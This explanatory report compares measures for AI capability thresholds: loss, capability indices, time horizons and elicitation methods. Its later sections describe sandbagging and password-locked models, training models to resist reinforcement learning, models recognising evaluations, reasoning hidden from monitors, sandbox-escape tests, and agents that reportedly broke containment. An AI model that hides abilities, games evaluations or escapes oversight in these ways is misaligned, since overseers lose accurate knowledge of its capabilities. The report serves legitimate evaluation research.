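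Loss doesn't have a dose-response relation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics only afterwards. Pachocki also acknowledges that loss has an unknown floor. It can't fall to zero because some text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 13%. Doses of poison don't have this problem, because an added milligram is the same amount whatever the starting dose.

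### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and an argument against using loss alone. As the main evidence, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models, taking their losses from OpenAI's chart and their capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

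The research group Epoch AI publishes the original index, which allows a partial check. The last column below comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Score on Epoch's public index (with interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
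| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

(The public score for GPT-4o is for the version of May 2024. Two later versions score about a point higher.)

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. For comparison, the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the public index. The lead over GPT-4o came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so barely affects the loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

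The public scores put the four models in the same order, and the intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so the central comparison holds. The public gap between GPT-4o and o3 is smaller, at about 18 points. The public scores are only a partly independent check, because Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and much of its data. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the agreement on order matters more than how closely the numbers match.

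Kaplan found the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The increase from 130 to 133 is less certain, because Epoch's interval for 3.6 Sonnet, which its table calls the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, runs from 129 to 139 and so includes 130.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. As Mowshowitz notes, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025. Over the same period, the score on Epoch's public index rose from 126 to 152. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen very little change.

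Stopping GPT-4.5 before o3 could have made sense. o3 had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had not. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation that later training builds on, and a better foundation may support a stronger model after the same later training. On this view, loss is some evidence of what a developer could build next. The disagreement is then about how much further developers can take the pretrained models they already have. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it plausible that later training alone could take today's pretrained models to superhuman skill at AI research. If they are right, a limit on loss would leave open one of the routes that worry people most.

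Kaplan's summary is that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound. A person who swallows less than EPA's reference dose of a chemical has some assurance of safety because the agency worked down from a dose that did no visible harm, but an unimpressive loss gives no such assurance about a model.

A limit on loss would also change how developers behave. According to Lorica, Anthropic says it would encourage them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. According to Faisal's account, developers might also pretrain smaller models and train them more heavily afterward, which could be less safe.

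### Comparing loss between developers

Loss figures from different companies are in different units, because loss is measured per token and each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 100 for each model. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model has a loss of 1.00 per token and the second has a loss of 0.77.

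Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so get a lower loss per token. A loss limit of 0.70 per token would bind Anthropic first for no good reason. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change.

Testers can fix this part of the problem by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models in the example the same score. Several people at OpenAI called such an adjustment easy when responding to objections like Davidmanheim's.

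The two companies also tested their models on different text. OpenAI used its own code and Anthropic used its own data, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model can be better at one and worse at the other. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that has seen it in training can reproduce it. It would also have to replace the text occasionally while keeping new results comparable with old ones.

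Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate manipulation. They imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, which an auditor would notice at once.

A milder version would be harder to catch. A developer could pick a kind of token that makes up 1% of the test text and train the model to give it a probability of about two in a billion, down from about one in seven. Each of those tokens would then add 20 to the sum instead of 2, raising the average by 0.18. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would report 0.88, slightly worse than GPT-4.5, and could be just as good as before at everything else. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little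 further to restore whatever the developer had suppressed. They admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company has technical reasons to stop training on next-token prediction. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to game than most other measures. That may well be right, but it depends on auditors having that access.

Even an accurately reported loss figure can rank two models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always have the better perplexity, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gets nine right with 99% confidence, and on the tenth gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1%. Model B gets seven right with 60% confidence, and gives the right answer a probability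 of 40% on the other three. Model A is more accurate, but its loss is 0.70 against Model B's 0.63, because its single confident mistake adds so much to the logarithmic loss. Averaging over millions of tokens dilutes such cases, but the few tokens that matter for a dangerous task may also carry little weight in the average.

Using loss as a limit, and not just as a measurement, creates a further problem. Companies would go on finding better training methods while they waited, and the unused methods would pile up. Somebody might steal them, or a company might leave the agreement and catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues want limits on that research too, but they still favour the proposal as it stands. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They also point out that nearly every scheme for slowing AI has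 some version of this problem.

### Capability indices

Kaplan would not rely on any one number. Faisal describes an alternative that combines a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies to verify the results. The capability score would include gains from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

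The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its number from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the method puts models and tests on a single scale and can score a model from any subset of the tests. In its usual form, the expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer finds the values of C and D that best fit all the known results at once.

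An outside group can calculate the index for any model it can test, without details of the tokenizer or training run, which makes models easy to compare. But the scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, let alone 15% more dangerous.

It is also less precise than a legal limit would require. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 150 in December 2025. Five models in Epoch's data score above 150, but only Gemini 3 Pro has an interval that lies entirely above it. GPT-5.2, for example, scores 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The developers of the four models other than Gemini 3 Pro could reasonably argue that their models had not crossed the limit.

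The averaging also hides differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 and o1 score 142.30 and 142.28, but a health agency could not tell from these scores which of them gives better advice on growing a virus. It would need a test on that subject, even though the main appeal of a single general score is that it avoids a separate test for each subject.

The index and the loss data give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. OpenAI's loss data show no acceleration until February 2026. Both can be right because they measure different stages of training, but a regulator using only the loss data would have warned of the acceleration nearly two years later than one using only the index.

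All such indices depend on a supply of tests that models still fail. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

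The formula shows why a test stops being useful before models reach the maximum score. With *a* set to 1, a model that goes from matching a test's difficulty to one point above it raises its score from 50% to 73%, but going from three points above to four raises it only from 95% to 98%, a difference that a few bad questions can hide. Adding harder tests solves the problem for a while, but the regulator then has to trust that the new tests are linked properly to the old scale, and so has to trust whoever chose them.

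### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, a more natural unit that means the same thing to everyone. The evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It reflects all of the model's training and the tools the evaluators gave it.

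In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A model's horizon is hard to measure once the model can complete most of the longest tasks in the test set. As a simplified example, suppose that a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task, so that a model with a 16-hour horizon has even odds on a 16-hour task and 4-to-1 odds on a four-hour one. Suppose also that the ten longest tasks in the set each take people 16 hours. If a model finishes eight of them, its odds are 4 to 1 and its estimated horizon is 64 hours. If it finishes nine, the odds are 9 to 1 and the estimate is 144 hours. If it finishes all ten, the estimate has no upper limit. A rule that took effect at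 100 hours would therefore cover a model that finished nine of these tasks but not one that finished eight.

Evaluators can delay the problem by building longer and harder tasks. But skilled people have to spend days on each long task to time it, and much of the work that takes people weeks can't be checked automatically. The tasks most relevant to danger are likely to be among the slowest and most expensive to add.

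Most of METR's tasks also involve software. A long horizon on them is fairly direct evidence of whether a model could do AI research or run a cyberattack by itself. It is little evidence of how much the model could help a person who wants one correct answer about a laboratory procedure. That answer might take the model ten seconds and save the person a month of failed attempts. The horizon is therefore a reasonable candidate for measuring risks from AI acting alone, but a poor one for risks from people who use AI as an adviser.

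### Imperfect measures as triggers

None of the four candidates could be decisive on its own, as the number of grams is in DOE's tables. But a number can still help decide which models get a closer look, and the Frontier Model Forum would use compute only in this way. The EU's threshold is not final either, because a provider can contest the result and regulators can designate a model on other grounds.

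This defence is strong because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer spends some money on tests, but if a dangerous model stays below it, nobody examines the model. Regulators should therefore set the threshold low, and they can tolerate a measure that often gives false alarms. Loss works better for this purpose than as a limit, because a very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, even though a mediocre loss is poor evidence that it is weak.

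Using several triggers would also catch more models than a single trigger. Suppose a regulator in early 2025 had examined any model with a loss below 0.89 *or* an index score above 140. It would have examined GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores, without having to decide which measure was right.

Larsen and colleagues defend a loss limit on similar grounds. They expect people to notice the crudest gaming, and think that a flawed standard could be amended over time if developers adopt it. Their worry about crowding out applies here, though they think the benefits outweigh it. A company that has passed one check, or a legislature that has enacted one law, may treat the subject as closed.

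A compute threshold used only to trigger further testing can be quite imprecise, but it still has to catch the models it is meant to catch. The American threshold of 10^26 operations now misses models at the frontier, and careful testing later cannot make up for this because the threshold does not trigger testing for those models.

### Correlation with capability and evidence of harm

People who defend these measures often cite how well they correlate with each other, but these correlations are all about capability. Models with more compute tend to have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to do better on tests, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still matches a model's apparent usefulness.

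In the glyphosate study, the toxicologists decided how much each group of rats got and kept everything else the same, so they had reason to attribute the harm they saw to the dose. Nobody assigned compute to models in this way. A model from 2026 has a lower loss than GPT-4, but it also has better data, more reinforcement learning, better tools and more users. If incidents also become more common, the correlation cannot show which of those changes was responsible, or whether limiting one of them would have reduced incidents.

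A developer could run an experiment closer to the rat study by training the same model design with several amounts of compute and keeping the later training and tools identical. That would show how compute affects capability. To learn about harm, researchers would also have to measure what people manage to do with each version. Some would rather use expected harm as the unit from the start.

There are also no outcomes to plot against these measurements, because the thresholds exist mainly to prevent events that kill thousands of people, and no AI model has caused one. Risk also depends on safeguards, so two copies of one model, one with its safeguards on and one with them off, present very different risks despite having identical compute and pretraining loss.

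Smaller incidents could begin to fill the gap if someone collected them. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's AI safety law requires reports of serious incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

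## Experiments showing that measured capability depends on the test

Every index score and time horizon depends on how evaluators run the model, and running the same model differently can produce a very different number. The way evaluators run a model, called elicitation, involves at least six separate choices.

### What evaluators can change

When evaluators test whether a model can break into a computer network, small changes to the prompt can affect the result. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

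A model may also refuse a prompt, and evaluators must decide how to count the refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, told a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, 45% of the model's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's test runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower its score to about 16%. The higher figure is the better guide to capability, because a refusal gives little evidence of what the model could have done.

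The evaluators can then give the model tools, such as the ability to run commands and read the results. They can build a scaffold, a program around the model that passes results back to it, saves notes when the work gets too long for the model's memory, and may divide the job among several copies. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the task. They choose how many attempts it gets and how much computing time each attempt may use, usually counted in tokens.

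A success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, unless the answer had leaked into its training data, while a failure shows only that this set-up did not bring the ability out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it performs well when tested, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count as reasonable. For example, translating French words with a French–English dictionary in the prompt would not show that the model knew French. Evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because they cannot rule out every reasonable prompt.

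A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but only on the test's own tasks, which may be easier than real ones. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no defenders might fail to break into a company whose staff monitor its network.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

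1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will usually look incompetent in a short test. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing all of them fail, and might reasonably record the task as too hard for the model. Someone who makes a hundred attempts will probably succeed at least once. The evaluator would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Ten failures in a row are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

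The formula overstates the danger if the attempts fail for a shared reason. A model that lacks a fact the task requires will fail on the hundredth attempt as it did on the first. An average success rate of 2% across many tasks could mean a 2% chance on each task, or it could mean certain success on one task in fifty and no chance on the rest, in which case extra attempts don't help.

The user also has to recognise a successful attempt. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked, but someone with a hundred different laboratory procedures from a model may need weeks to try one, and may not learn why it failed. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger problem for thresholds on cyberattacks than for thresholds on biological weapons.

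In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it would have had an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Whether the model counts as able to carry out the attack therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

### Token budgets and scaffolds

Short tests were easier to justify for older models, which soon got stuck and rarely benefited from extra computing time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran older and newer models on their own private hacking tasks with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. Irregular allowed 1,000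 turns.

Recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as unsolved.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the same model would be far below a regulatory threshold of 20% at 2 million tokens, reach it at about 14 million, and be well above it at 50 million. Testing with the largest budget is inexpensive, since AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

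AISI's samples were too small to determine exact success rates, and all the tasks involved hacking. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue in the same way on all software engineering tasks.

The Decoder reports a similar effect in a study by Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus also estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it would take about ten months of new models to match the increase from the larger token budget.

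Newer models also gain more from long budgets. An evaluator who keeps the same modest budget every year will therefore underestimate each generation's capabilities by more than the last, unintentionally making the test more lenient.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps each task at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the cap it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the cap because near-perfect scores give no usable time horizon, and it acknowledges that its results understate what models can do. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but a regulator who compared the capped results with a danger threshold would underestimate the models' capability.

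Evaluators have also used larger exercises called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) report results from such ranges at different token budgets. In its own range experiment, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models.

Better scaffolds can produce large gains too. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent set-ups on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The ratio alone doesn't show how capable the team was, since a rise from 2% to 9% would give about the same ratio as one from 20% to 86%. But a developer who tested only single agents could have missed most of what customers might achieve with the same model.

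AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, which is awkward for a threshold that attaches to the model.

### Models trained to hide an ability

In most tests, nobody knows how much ability the evaluators missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether other methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied *password-locked* models in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a model that was good at programming to give its best answer when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the bad answers of a much smaller model. The researchers could measure the model's full ability by using the password, so they knew how much an evaluator without it would have to recover. They repeated the experiment for mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions.

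On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the true level no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic had tried to bring out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude.

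The experiments also tested reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. It often worked, but it did badly at mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

Unlike the 2024 experiments, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included an opponent trying to fool the evaluators. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed their ability) on some tests. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives, to make the honest ones look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

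The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

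Fine-tuning nevertheless restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, using just one correct example of the test task. The blue team still struggled to tell which models had been sandbagging, because fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too. For a threshold, recovering the ability usually matters more than detecting concealment, because a regulator who learns that a model can help make a pathogen needs safeguards whether or not the model was hiding it.

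But fine-tuning on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not recover the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that fine-tuning on examples from a subject they had not locked helped little. An evaluator therefore has to guess roughly where a hidden ability lies before looking for it.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, successfully trained models to resist reinforcement learning, one of the methods that had often worked in 2024. In a common version of that method, a model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group fails, they all equal the average, and training has nothing to strengthen. If a model gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight answers would contain one.

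Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid giving good answers to questions about biosecurity or AI research while performing normally elsewhere. Their scores on those questions stayed low through further reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly recovered the hidden ability, and monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could detect the strategy. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back in this way when they have enough information about their training, though they were less likely to act on such plans than to reason about them.

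*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it is underperforming with its activity when the researchers have written the beginning of its answer, which brings back part of the hidden ability. The researchers avoid using the password that unlocks the ability, even to develop the method, because an evaluator who had it would not need to elicit anything. Training also alters the internal activity of one of their test models, which they assume makes the ability harder to recover.

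### Why a planted ability is easier to find

These experiments resemble a routine check in chemistry. A laboratory adds a known amount of a pesticide to a water sample and sees whether its instrument detects all of it. An instrument that misses half of the pesticide needs repair, but even one that detects all of it may miss a contaminant that nobody thought to test for.

A researcher who plants an ability in a model knows what it is, has a test for it, and knows what score full recovery should produce, but an evaluator looking for an unknown ability lacks all three. If fine-tuning raises the model's score from 20% to 50%, the evaluator can't tell whether the true level is 50% or 90%.

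Greenblatt and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. Their models could follow a simple rule about a password, whereas real abilities may stay hidden for more complicated reasons. They had also trained the full ability into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a small artificial task, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to reveal it. The number of examples was still low, but the difference shows that how an ability was hidden affects how easily evaluators can find it.

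The best method also depends on having correct examples. Specialists could write them for a known pathogen, though the examples would be dangerous documents, but nobody could write them for a task that no human can do yet. Planted-ability experiments are therefore more informative about dangers that experts already understand than about a model that has surpassed the experts.

A method that fails to reveal a planted ability is probably unreliable elsewhere, so the experiments are good at exposing weak methods. They can't show how often evaluators overlook abilities in ordinary models, because nobody has a sample of overlooked abilities to count.

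### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the case to a developer hiding a model's abilities from auditors, but a model might also change its behaviour without its developer intending it.

Models now often recognise tests. 凤凰网科技, citing AISI's publication of December 2, 2026, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

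A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own tests. Investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the test result.

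Researchers can estimate how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by editing its reasoning and observing what it does next. According to the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, one team did this with OpenAI models trained against scheming. Removing signs of test awareness from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Test awareness therefore concealed a substantial part of the bad behaviour in that experiment, though the size of the effect may well differ in newer models.

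Suppose a threshold is based on how often a model tries to escape its developer's control, and evaluators see no attempts in 1,000 runs. If in 96% of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 remain in which it did not. Seeing no attempts in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. Even those 40 runs might not represent normal use, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

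Test recognition is less of a problem for capability thresholds. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam, and recognizing a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. A high score remains good evidence of capability whether or not the model recognized the test. A low score is a concern when the test was obvious and the model may have had a motive to conceal its ability. An evaluator can respond by fine-tuning the model on correct examples, which worked in all the password experiments described above, or by making the test more like ordinary work.

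Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a weaker check. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down could also plan to underperform without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, although nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra does this.

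In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI called the result encouraging but said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

AI models have no full equivalent of the road test that caught Volkswagen. A car produces exhaust on every journey, but a model may go through millions of ordinary conversations without anyone asking it to use a dangerous capability.

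### The comparison with nuclear criticality

Physical hazards can depend on their set-up too. In plutonium, a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The material is *critical* when each generation of neutrons produces an equally large next generation, which keeps the reaction going. (This is a different question from how much plutonium a state needs for a weapon, which the IAEA's 8 kg addresses.)

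The mass of plutonium needed to sustain a chain reaction depends on its form, shape and surroundings. A bare sphere of plutonium-239 metal becomes critical at about 10 kg. Surrounding the sphere with a material that reflects escaping neutrons back into it can roughly halve that mass. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, so plutonium dissolved in water and surrounded by more water can become critical at about half a kilogram. A long, thin tube can safely hold a large amount of the same solution because so many neutrons escape through its sides.

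The critical mass varies about twentyfold with the arrangement, at least as much as many of the AI results above. Engineers can manage this variation because they can calculate the worst credible case. They know the variables, which include mass, shape, density, moderation (the slowing of neutrons) and reflection, and they have experimentally tested equations for how neutrons travel. They can assume that a room floods and that the plutonium mixes with the amount of water that minimizes the critical mass, then set a limit below that mass.

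Plutonium mixed with water has a worst case because some water makes a chain reaction easier, but too much dilutes the plutonium and absorbs neutrons. As water is added, the critical mass therefore falls to a minimum and then rises again. Nobody has found a comparable worst case for elicitation, and the models AISI tested were probably still improving at 100 million tokens. Each further gain takes roughly twice as many tokens as the last, so an evaluator could extend the curve to the largest sum an attacker might plausibly spend, but it would not account for tools and scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

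Fine-tuning on correct examples is the closest thing to a worst-case test, and it has an excellent record of recovering abilities that researchers planted in models. But it recovers only what a model could do if asked in the right way, not what it could do with better software, more helpers or much more time. Evaluators therefore can't set limits for each dangerous subject from fine-tuning alone. They would have to combine its results with the gains from these other sources, and they have no equation for how the gains add up.

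A threshold can therefore still work even if measured capability depends on the test set-up. For AI, however, nobody can calculate how bad the worst credible set-up would be, so regulators can only make an allowance for what testing missed.

### Matching a realistic attacker

A threshold for misuse has to cover what attackers are likely to achieve, so evaluators may not need to find the absolute limit of a model's abilities. They can try to match or exceed the attackers' effort instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the most direct way to do this, a *threat simulation*. For a biological threat, evaluators might ask two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, and compare how often each group succeeds.

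This reply is strong when attackers have limited access. A developer's evaluators can switch off the safeguards, fine-tune the model and hire specialists, while a criminal with an ordinary account can do none of these. If the evaluators try hard and still fail, the criminal's chances are probably poor.

Irregular's *cost per success* is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $500 on average, which many criminals could afford. Reporting the same result as a 98% failure rate would make it sound reassuring. Irregular expects the cost per success to be very high at small budgets, fall as larger budgets produce more successes, and rise again when models waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, but larger budgets could still help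 an attacker.

Time and ingenuity limit evaluators' ability to match attackers in this way more than money does. At $10 each, a hundred attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $100,000, which is little to a large AI developer. But evaluators may have only weeks before a release, and afterwards thousands of people can spend months looking for better prompts and scaffolds and sharing what they find. If the model's weights are public, those people can also fine-tune it.

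The reply also holds only if there is an attacker whose effort someone can estimate. A well-funded state may be willing to spend far more than any evaluator. When the concern is that a model might act on its own, there may be no attacker, and evaluators have to consider what the model could do with the tools, time and copies of itself it could obtain.

Evaluators can at least state how much effort they put into a test. "The model failed" is much less useful than "the model failed in 100 attempts of 50 million tokens each, with these tools and after this fine-tuning". AISI wants evaluators to publish such limits, including caps on time and spending. Some organisations do so, but inconsistently. Without those details, a regulator can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the capability or because the test was too short.

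## Company and evaluator records of thresholds overtaken by new models

Even a well-documented test describes only one model on one occasion. Developers now release new models every few months, so regulators also need to know how long a threshold and the tests it relies on will stay useful.

### Review times and the pace of change

Regulators of physical hazards work slowly. In a standard cancer study, toxicologists dose rats for two years, most of a rat's life, and then spend months examining the tissue. US law gives federal agencies up to two years between reviews of the *select agent* list, which names the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with three schedules of listed chemicals. Its members first agreed to add to them in 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent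 in Salisbury, England, and decades after Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents.

Novichok agents were known to be dangerous before they were listed, but slow updates are generally acceptable in these regimes because the listed agents don't change and new ones are rare.

AI models improve much faster. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, double about every 3.6 months. Over two years, they would therefore grow by a factor of:

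2^(24 ÷ 3.6) = 2^6.67 ≈ 102

The table applies the same formula to shorter periods. The 30-day window comes from an executive order of June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework to let the US government test the most advanced models before release. The six-month period is the gap between Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports. The last column uses an older doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

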